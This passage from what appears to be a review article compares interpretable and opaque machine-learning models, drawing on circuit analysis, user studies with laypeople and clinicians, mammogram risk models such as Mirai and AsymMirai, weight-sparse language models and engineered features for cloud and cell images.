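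In the second study, the score often rose as the researchers removed connections. It peaked at 188% of the full network's score, with a median of 13.3% of connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network contains competing pathways that inhibit each other. A circuit that scores nearly twice as high as the network may show which connections favour a category, but it does not accurately describe how the network behaves. Understanding the network's mistakes would also require the removed connections.

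### From named features to a whole decision

These methods explain different parts of how a network classifies an image. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a zebra. A sparse autoencoder may reveal an active feature for black and white stripes on the animal's side, and a person can check how much that feature adds to the zebra score. A circuit shows which heads and blocks passed on the information that mattered to the classification. Neither explains how the network turned the pixels into a feature for stripes, or why it treats these stripes differently from those on a shirt.

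Each node in a transformer circuit is a large calculation. An MLP block in a ViT-B contains about 4.7 million weights but counts as a single node. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of the neurons inside each edge, which would link the two steps more closely. For the curve detectors, researchers completed both steps and tested the result by rebuilding the circuit, but only for one early stage of an old network.

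No overall figure exists for how much of a vision network people understand, and the percentages above can't be combined to give one. An autoencoder may reproduce 90% of the variance in a layer even if nobody can name its features, and a circuit with 10% of the edges may preserve a classification even if nobody knows what its nodes compute. The studies here explain small parts of a network, but none meets the stricter standard of following an accurate network's complete calculation from the pixels to the label.

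Even if every feature had a name, there might be too much to read. Colin and colleagues' autoencoder for ViT-B has up to 38 active features on each of 196 patches, or up to 7,448 values for a single photograph in the last layer alone. The eleven earlier layers would also need descriptions, as would the connections between layers. A person could follow the full description only if someone first found a much shorter version that still gave the right predictions.

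## Experiments with human users

In most accuracy comparisons, a model counts as interpretable because of its form, such as a tree, a GAM or a short formula. Experiments are needed to find out whether people understand such a model and, separately, whether they make better decisions with it.

### Apartment prices in New York

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear model that used either two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference between the groups came from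 how the researchers presented the model, not from its accuracy.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A control group had no model.

People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing its predictions. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so they could roughly work out the prediction in their heads. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-variable model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than the control group but worse than the model alone, so they would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

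The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake by the model. Each had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms, and the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there are. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's weights corrected the inflated prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

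In the third experiment, everyone estimated all the prices before seeing the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a warning about it. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when they got no warning, but the groups did not differ significantly when the warning was shown.

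This supports the information-overload explanation and suggests that a simple change to the display can remove the harm. It doesn't show that visible weights help people catch errors. In the first two experiments, the eight-variable model with visible weights also led to the worst estimates, which is a reason for caution about showing users an EBM with dozens of curves.

### Teachers and property workers

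*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies, each with 168 participants who worked in relevant fields. In one, the participants worked in primary and secondary education, and the data were records of Portuguese students, some of whom failed their final year. In the other, they worked in property rental and leasing, and the data were house sales in King County, Washington. The model in the housing study predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000, to help tax assessors choose which houses to inspect.

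Each participant worked with one readable model and one black box, in random order. The readable model was either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. The black box was a random forest, with or without a chart of SHAP values. Participants predicted each model's output for one student or house, and named the variable that most affected its output overall. They also rated how well they understood each model and how confusing they found it.

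Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task. People predicted the output best with the plain random forest in the education study and with the random forest plus SHAP in the housing study. They were worst at naming the most important variable when using the decision tree, because many chose the variable at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the ratings. According to the results section, people found the readable models more confusing, but according to the discussion, there was no difference on any of the four measures.

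The tasks may have been too easy for people using the black box. Every participant first read an overview that ranked the variables by importance, so people with a random forest had already seen the answer to the second task. A teacher who knows nothing about the model can also guess that it will flag a student with several past failures. With 160 answers for each type of model in each study, a real difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected.

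The table below gives each model's overall accuracy and its precision, the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases it ranked highest. Precision matters here because the school could tutor only a quarter of its cases and the assessors could inspect only a quarter of theirs.

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
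| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. But the model with the large lead in precision on the housing data was XGBoost, which no participant used. The random forest that they did use had the same precision as the decision tree on the housing data and as linear regression on the student data. The study is better evidence that a tree diagram or a formula can confuse people who work in the field than that opaque models are both more accurate and easier to understand.

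### Ratings and overconfidence

DARPA's chart placed techniques along a smooth curve from accurate to explainable. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) tested this by measuring how explainable end users found five common algorithms on four datasets, with both low and high stakes. They found that the trade-off was much less gradual than the usual straight line and that it changed with the situation. In a later dissertation, Herm describes three groups of algorithms by explainability. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) advise against such rankings.

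These rankings depend on what users perceive, and people can feel they understand a model when they don't. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several kinds of explanation. People understood the stated content better from a chart of feature importance than from a display of the model's structure, although the structure contains complete information about the model. They were also overconfident in the conclusions they drew about things the explanations left out, and the easiest explanations were the most likely to mislead them.

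Even machine learning practitioners can misunderstand interpretability tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) relates their misunderstandings to bounded rationality, the tendency to settle for a good-enough answer when time and attention are limited. Designers often make these tools interactive in the hope that users will think more carefully, but interactivity did not help in the paper's experiment.

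Choosing a different readable model for each person may not help much either. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) used feedback to match users with settings for an EBM that predicts demand for rental bikes, choosing from 92 settings with similar accuracy. The 108 participants ended up with a variety of models, but those with personalized models did not draw significantly better insights than those without. Both groups reported a strong understanding, so a model with only five variables may have left little room for improvement.

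### Prototypes and bird photographs

For images, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested in *HIVE* whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies on Mechanical Turk with 50 people in each. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet, which are to some degree readable by design, and GradCAM, a post hoc method that highlights the image regions that influenced a prediction. Most participants could not identify the bird species themselves, and Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

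In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. If correct and wrong predictions were equally common, participants would have judged about 60% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. With ProtoTree, they accepted 66.0% of the correct predictions and 62.8% of the wrong ones, which is hardly better than guessing.

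In a harder task, people saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was right. For pictures that the model had classified correctly, they chose the right species this often:

| Method | Right choice (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| GradCAM | 71.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% |
| BagNet | 45.6% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% |

GradCAM, the post hoc method, did best, and the tree of prototypes did worst. But when the model was wrong, success fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet, so people did little better than chance in the cases where help matters most. Kim and colleagues did not run this part of the test for the two prototype networks.

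One reason for the poor results may be that people and networks disagree about which patches look alike. The correlation between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores was only 0.06. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so the tree format itself was not the problem.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for hiding the activation values that the models use, sorting prototypes by class in a way that many of these models do not, and asking for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full ones overwhelmed people in pilot tests. For example, ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, but participants made only the last two decisions. The results therefore apply to shortened explanations, but the full ones might have been even harder to use.

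Participants still wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. On average, they required 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for a high-risk use such as driving. Many prototype networks lose less accuracy than that. However, the answers were hypothetical, and the participants had just had trouble using the explanations they said they valued.

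### Clinicians

Laypeople may be the wrong judges of some explanations. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), which applies ProtoPNet to mammograms, argues that people without a background in the task can hardly assess whether the matched patches are valid, so it asked an experienced radiologist for feedback.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, went further and measured clinicians' performance. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with a prototype network's predictions, and finally with its predictions and explanations. The average errors were:

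| Who made the estimate | Average error in days |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 |
| Clinicians with predictions | 15.7 |
| Clinicians with predictions and explanations | 14.3 |
| Network alone | 9.4 |

The predictions helped the clinicians judge fetal age a great deal. The further gain from explanations was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with them. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and since everyone saw the explanations last, practice could account for some of the gain. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about them beforehand predicted who would improve. The task was also unfamiliar, because clinicians normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

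Other medical studies have had better results. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It lists 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence, but three of these also found some over-reliance or bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

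### Two conclusions and the replies to them

One possible conclusion is that interpretability has too little practical value to justify giving up any accuracy. If people make no better decisions with a readable model, a court or hospital should choose the most accurate one.

Defenders of readable models can object, with some justification, that most of these experiments used laypeople on short tasks with nothing at stake. Participants in the apartment experiments were paid between $1.00 and $2.50 regardless of performance, and they spent only a few minutes with a model, whereas a lender or doctor might use one for years. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the teachers in their study had no connection with a real student. But the weak results for practitioners and clinicians suggest that expertise alone does not guarantee a benefit.

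A stronger reply is that the experiments tested only one use of a readable model, which is to help someone with a single case. An auditor reads a model to check whether it relies on something it should not, such as race, and an analyst may read it to find errors in the data. Neither has to reread the model for every prediction. Researchers found the asthma rule and the missing heart rates in the pneumonia data this way, and experiments in which people judge one apartment or bird at a time would not measure that benefit.

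Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked at their model's weights to design apartments that would fool it, and saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The weights distracted participants but helped the researchers find the model's main flaw, because the researchers were looking for one and had time.

The other conclusion is that interpretability is too vague a concept for anyone to state a trade-off. The experiments partly support this, because models rank differently on different measures of understanding, which a chart with a single axis for explainability cannot show. Showing the apartment model's weights made it easier to simulate but made its errors harder to correct. In Bell and colleagues' education study, the plain random forest was best for predicting the output, while linear regression was among the best for naming the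 most important variable.

But we can still make the comparison if we say which property we mean. For example, we can ask how much accuracy a model loses if a field worker must be able to calculate its predictions by hand, or if an auditor must be able to see the effect of each variable. Grote and Buchholz likewise argue that the trade-off can be resolved once the model's domain and purpose are clear.

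### The accuracy of the person and the model together

If a person makes the final decision, the right measure is how often that decision is correct, not the model's accuracy alone. The person raises that rate by correcting the model's errors and lowers it by overruling its correct predictions.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and an opaque model predicts correctly for 900 of them and a readable model for 880. With the opaque model, doctors correct 20 of the 100 errors but also overrule 20 correct predictions, so 900 decisions are right. With the readable model, they can see when a prediction depends on a fact that is misleading for a particular patient. They correct 50 of the 120 errors and again overrule 20 correct predictions, so 910 decisions are right. The less accurate model leads to more correct decisions because the doctors add a net 30 to its total and none to the opaque model's.

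The experiments show that this isn't guaranteed. In the first two apartment experiments, people corrected the readable model less, which would make its disadvantage larger. The clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study were also much less accurate with the network's help than the network was alone. If that were true in practice, the hospital would get the best estimates by leaving the clinicians out, and readability would not affect the score.

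People are most useful when they know something the model does not take into account. For the apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made the best estimates, people with a model did worse, and the model alone did worst. A hospital that expects many unusual patients therefore has more reason to keep a doctor involved than one whose patients resemble the training data.

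How people receive the model's advice may matter as much as its form. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases and hiding the weights until they ask for them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues instead for having the person and the model judge each case independently and combining their answers with a rule. The person would not need to interpret the model, so an opaque model would work as well as a readable one of equal accuracy.

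The apartment experiments could not test the hospital example, because they deliberately kept the models' accuracy equal. Bell and colleagues measured the models' accuracy on data and people's understanding in a survey, but not how accurate people's decisions would be. A direct test would give one group the best opaque model and another a slightly less accurate readable one, then count each group's correct decisions on the same cases. Those cases would need to include enough unusual ones for people's corrections to matter.

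## Cases that separate noisy outcomes from raw inputs

Loan tables and photographs differ both in the noise of the outcome and in the meaning of the inputs, so comparing the two can't show which difference keeps the best vision models opaque. There are four possible combinations:

| | Near-certain outcome | Noisy outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful inputs | Parity of yes-or-no columns, wind-tunnel readings | Loan default, reoffending |
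| Raw inputs | Chairs and birds in photographs | Future breast cancer from mammograms |

Most of the evidence comes from studies of loans, reoffending and photographs. The parity and mammogram cases are more useful for separating the effects of noisy outcomes and raw inputs, because each differs from the loan tables in only one of those factors.

### Meaningful columns with certain outcomes

The earlier example with ten switches also works with three. Suppose a table has three columns that are each 0 or 1, all eight combinations are equally common, and the label is "yes" exactly when an odd number of columns are 1. No single column or pair of columns carries any information about the label, so an EBM predicts 50% for every case. A tree with eight leaves, one for each combination, is always right.

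The EBM's failure comes partly from how the software fits it. Someone could write this score by hand, using only single columns and pairs:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − 0.75.

If a positive score means "yes", the score is right for seven of the eight combinations of the three columns. When all three columns are 1, the score is −3.75 but should be positive. That one error is as large as the seven correct scores combined, so a model fitted by grading its probabilities predicts 50% for everyone.

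With twenty columns, the label still changes whenever any one column changes, so a perfect tree needs a leaf for every combination, or 1,048,576 leaves, which is too many to read. But the rule still fits in one sentence: the label is "yes" if an odd number of columns are 1. A model that is allowed to count can use this rule, which makes it readable and free of errors. The trade-off is severe if the model may test only one column at a time, so readability depends on which operations are allowed.

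The vocabulary also affects how much data the analyst needs. To fill in the tree, the analyst must see every combination, which takes more than a million rows. If the analyst considers only rules of the form "an odd number of the columns on this list are 1", thirty rows will usually be enough to find the right list. There are about a million possible lists, but each row eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones.

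Parity is an artificial puzzle, but TabArena's wind-tunnel table is a real example in which meaningful inputs almost fully determine the outcome. The EBM trailed a strong neural network by a wide margin on that table, though a suitable formula might close the gap. TabArena has few other tables of this kind, partly because its creators excluded those generated by formulas.

A readable model can be accurate even when the inputs fully determine the outcome. If a bank refuses exactly those applicants whose income is below a fixed amount, a decision tree with one question predicts its decisions perfectly. When the inputs are meaningful and the outcome is certain, the difficulty of building a model that is both readable and accurate depends on whether the true rule can be stated briefly in terms the reader accepts.

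### Mammograms

Mirai is a neural network that predicts a patient's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Its developers trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients. It uses four X-ray images, one from above and one at an angle for each breast. A CNN turns each image into a grid of features, and a transformer combines the features to predict the risk for each time horizon.

In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), with Rudin among the senior researchers, looked for a simpler model that would do the same job as Mirai. They first tested Mirai on altered examinations in which one breast was a mirror image of the other. Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even when the images showed lesions that needed attention, so it evidently relied on differences between the two breasts.

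AsymMirai keeps Mirai's CNN but replaces the transformer with a comparison. It subtracts the features of one breast from those of the other at each location, finds the area with the largest difference in each view, and averages the two results:

risk score = ½ × (largest difference from above + largest difference at an angle).

A radiologist can see each of these areas as a box on the mammogram. The AUCs on the same examinations were:

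| Years ahead | Patients | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The differences between the two models are significant in a test that accounts for both having scored the same patients, although Donnelly and colleagues describe the models as performing similarly and the confidence intervals overlap. A gap of 0.05 is about ten times the average gap between the EBM and a strong neural network on TabArena's tables with yes-or-no outcomes. AsymMirai loses this much accuracy even though it is only partly interpretable, since a reader can see where the breasts differ most but not how the CNN computed the features.

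These figures also allow a rough check on the effect of noise, because the images and models stay the same as the horizon lengthens while the outcome becomes harder to predict. At one year, some of the cancers may already be present in the image. If the later years only added random noise, both models' leads over guessing would shrink in proportion, and the gap between them would fall from 0.05 to about 0.03, but it stayed at 0.05. However, the difference between 0.03 and 0.05 is well within the statistical uncertainty, and fewer patients had five years of follow-up. AsymMirai could also be at a disadvantage because it gives one score for all five horizons, while Mirai gives five. The results therefore neither support nor refute the theory about noise.

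Nobody knows the lowest error achievable on this task, so Mirai's modest scores could reflect inherent uncertainty about who will develop cancer or features that the model fails to detect. Its performance also depends on the population. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found a C-index of 0.63 among Mexican women. The C-index is similar to AUC, and guessing also gives 0.5.

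AsymMirai's boxes help a reader notice some errors. For one 73-year-old patient who did not develop cancer, AsymMirai predicted high risk because of poor positioning in one of the images. Mirai also ranked her risk high, at the 84th percentile, but gave only a number, so a radiologist could not have told that something was wrong. Donnelly and colleagues found a three-year AUC of 0.92 among 183 patients for whom AsymMirai highlighted nearly the same area in successive screenings. That figure is uncertain because only five patients in the wider group of 549 developed cancer.

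A better CNN may recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a new one on 821,326 mammograms and matching text, and used it in both AsymMirai and Mirai. On patients from Boston, AsymMirai's AUC rose by roughly 26% to 36%, depending on the horizon. The new version of Mirai scored 0.85, against 0.87 for the original. The test favours the new AsymMirai, because Ghosh and colleagues trained it on other patients from the same source and taught it to imitate Mirai's predictions. Still, the result suggests that the comparison step was not the only reason for the original AsymMirai's lower accuracy. As with the bird classifiers, the improvement came largely from the CNN, which nobody can interpret.

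Other researchers have used the asymmetry score inside a more complicated model. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) describes a network that tracks whether the most asymmetric area stays in the same place across screenings and gives more weight to areas that do.

### Language models

Rudin groups language with vision as a non-noisy problem. This is true of some language tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is in French, but less true of predicting the next word, which large language models are trained to do. After "she put the book on the", the next word could be "table", "shelf" or "floor", and no model can reliably predict which.

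Noise alone is not enough to make simple models competitive. A table of how often each word follows the previous two predicts the next word far less accurately than a large network does.

Sample size explains much of this, because language models train on enough text to detect very small differences between models. Suppose one model gives the actual next word a probability that is typically 1% higher than another model does. Models are usually scored by the logarithm of this probability, so the first model leads by about 0.01 on average. If the lead varies between words with a standard deviation of 1, its standard error is about 0.03 over 1,000 words and 0.001 over a million, so only the larger sample would reliably detect it. Real text would require more words because neighbouring words are related, but there is plenty of text.

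The amount of noise also varies from word to word. The name of a character from the previous page or the bracket that closes a line of code may be almost certain. A large network can get better at predicting these even if other words remain unpredictable.

Language doesn't fit neatly into either row of the table, because a word means more by itself than a pixel but less than a column such as age. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a lender, depending on the words around it.

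### A measured trade-off in language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much capability a language model loses when its developers make it easier to interpret. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections for a person to trace. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

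Unlike DARPA's chart, Gao and colleagues' comparison has units on both axes. They measure capability by how well a model predicts code. For interpretability, they use 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they remove as much of the model as they can while keeping its performance at a set level. They then count the remaining connections, with fewer connections meaning a more readable circuit.

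At equal capability, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary one. One circuit, which needs only nine connections, ends a piece of quoted text in the code with the matching single or double quotation mark. An early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

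Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake, which suggests that the circuit revealed something about those models too.

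For a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. More computing can therefore ease the trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

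A small circuit isn't always easy to understand. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, which took about a day each. All 20 tasks also have a clear right answer, so the circuits explain only the near-certain part of a noisy problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some further support by reporting that people can explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

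### Turning raw inputs into meaningful ones

Replacing raw inputs with meaningful ones and measuring how much accuracy is lost tests more directly whether the raw inputs are the obstacle. Breiman did something like this when he turned mass spectra into yes-or-no questions about chlorine.

Arctic cloud detection is a later example. Clouds are hard to distinguish from snow and ice in satellite images because both are bright and cold. MISR, an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite, photographs each place from several angles. *Daytime Arctic cloud detection based on multi-angle satellite data with case studies* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2008) reduced MISR's images to three features: how closely the views from different angles agree, how much the brightness varies within a small area, and how the brightness changes with the angle. Slides from the year before, *Arctic Cloud Detection based on Multi-angle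 and Hyperspectral Satellite Images* (Yu, 2007), reported that an algorithm based on three features agreed with expert labels 87% of the time on average. Adding labels from MODIS, another instrument on the same satellite, raised this to 94%.

In *Detection of daytime arctic clouds using MISR and MODIS data*, Shi, Clothiaux and colleagues (2007) used about five million expert labels to compare designed features with the original measurements, training the same kind of classifier on each. On partly cloudy scenes, accuracy was 93.74% with the brightness measurements from both instruments and 93.40% with the designed features, a difference of only a third of a percentage point. However, the classifier was a fairly simple statistical model, so a modern CNN might extract more from the images.

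In *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning*, Soelistyo and Lowe (2024) used a neural network to find the meaningful features. The task was to tell from a microscope image whether a cell was about to divide. At that stage, called metaphase, the cell's genetic material lines up in a narrow bar, while at other times it is spread through the nucleus.

They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it, on about 2.1 million images. By changing one number at a time and looking at the reconstruction, they found that two of the 32 numbers described the size of the central cell's genetic material and two described how elongated it was. Software that searches for formulas then produced this rule, in which a positive result means metaphase:

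z₂₉(z₁₇² + z₂₁²) − e^(e^z₃).

Here z₃ and z₂₉ describe size, and z₁₇ and z₂₁ describe elongation. If the shape is perfectly round, the first term is 0 and the result is always negative. If z₃ is 0, z₂₉ is 1, z₁₇ is 2 and z₂₁ is 0, the result is 4 − 2.7 = 1.3, so the rule predicts metaphase. Raising z₃ to 1, which means a larger shape, increases the second term to about 15 and reverses the prediction.

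Over ten runs, the formulas averaged 97.4% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for an ordinary CNN, so they made almost nine times as many mistakes (2.6% versus 0.3%). Soelistyo and Lowe instead emphasize that the formulas keep about 98% of the accuracy of more complex models.

The formula uses only the central cell, so some of the lost accuracy may come from ignoring clues that a biologist would not want the model to use. A more complex classifier trained on the same 32 numbers was right 99.0% of the time, but Soelistyo and Lowe could reverse its answers by changing only the neighbouring cells. Crowding is related to cell division in these images but is not part of what defines metaphase.

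The autoencoder remains opaque, so a reader can follow the calculation only from the four numbers onwards. Soelistyo and Lowe also acknowledge that the task was simple, since a trained person can easily tell the two kinds of cell apart.

In *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography* (2021), Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues used a prototype network to classify the edges of breast lesions, which may be smooth or spiky, before predicting whether a lesion was malignant. They found that it classified the edges no less accurately than a black-box network trained on the same data. Describing a visible lesion is an easier problem for an interpretable model than predicting a cancer years ahead, because radiologists can already name the relevant feature.

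### The separate effects of noise and meaning

In these cases, the meaning of the inputs mainly affects whether a person can read the model. A reader can trace the Arctic cloud features back to the measurements because people defined how to calculate them. In the mammogram and cell models, a network calculates the features, so a reader can follow only the last steps.

Noisy outcomes seem to have a weaker and less consistent effect than raw inputs. Noise may explain why readable models do so well on tabular loan data, but it did not make readable and black-box models equally accurate on mammograms, and large networks still do better on language despite it. The amount of data and the readable model's vocabulary also matter, but a two-by-two table leaves out both.

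These cases are too few for a firm conclusion. One is a puzzle, the mammogram comparison rests mainly on one pair of models, and the successful conversions may be unusual, since researchers have little reason to publish designed features that failed. The cases also differ in many ways besides noise and meaning.

An experiment could change one factor at a time. To remove the meaning from a loan table without changing the noise, an analyst could put age and debt on the same scale and replace them with two mixtures:

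u = 0.6 × age + 0.8 × debt, and v = 0.8 × age − 0.6 × debt.

Mixing the columns loses no information. An ordinary linear model could undo the mixing and would predict exactly as well as before, but its weights would mean little to anyone who didn't know how the columns were mixed. Trees and GAMs might also become less accurate, and the size of the drop would show how much they depend on meaningful columns. To change only the noise, the analyst could flip a share of the training and test labels in a photograph collection and measure whether the accuracy gap between readable and opaque classifiers closes.
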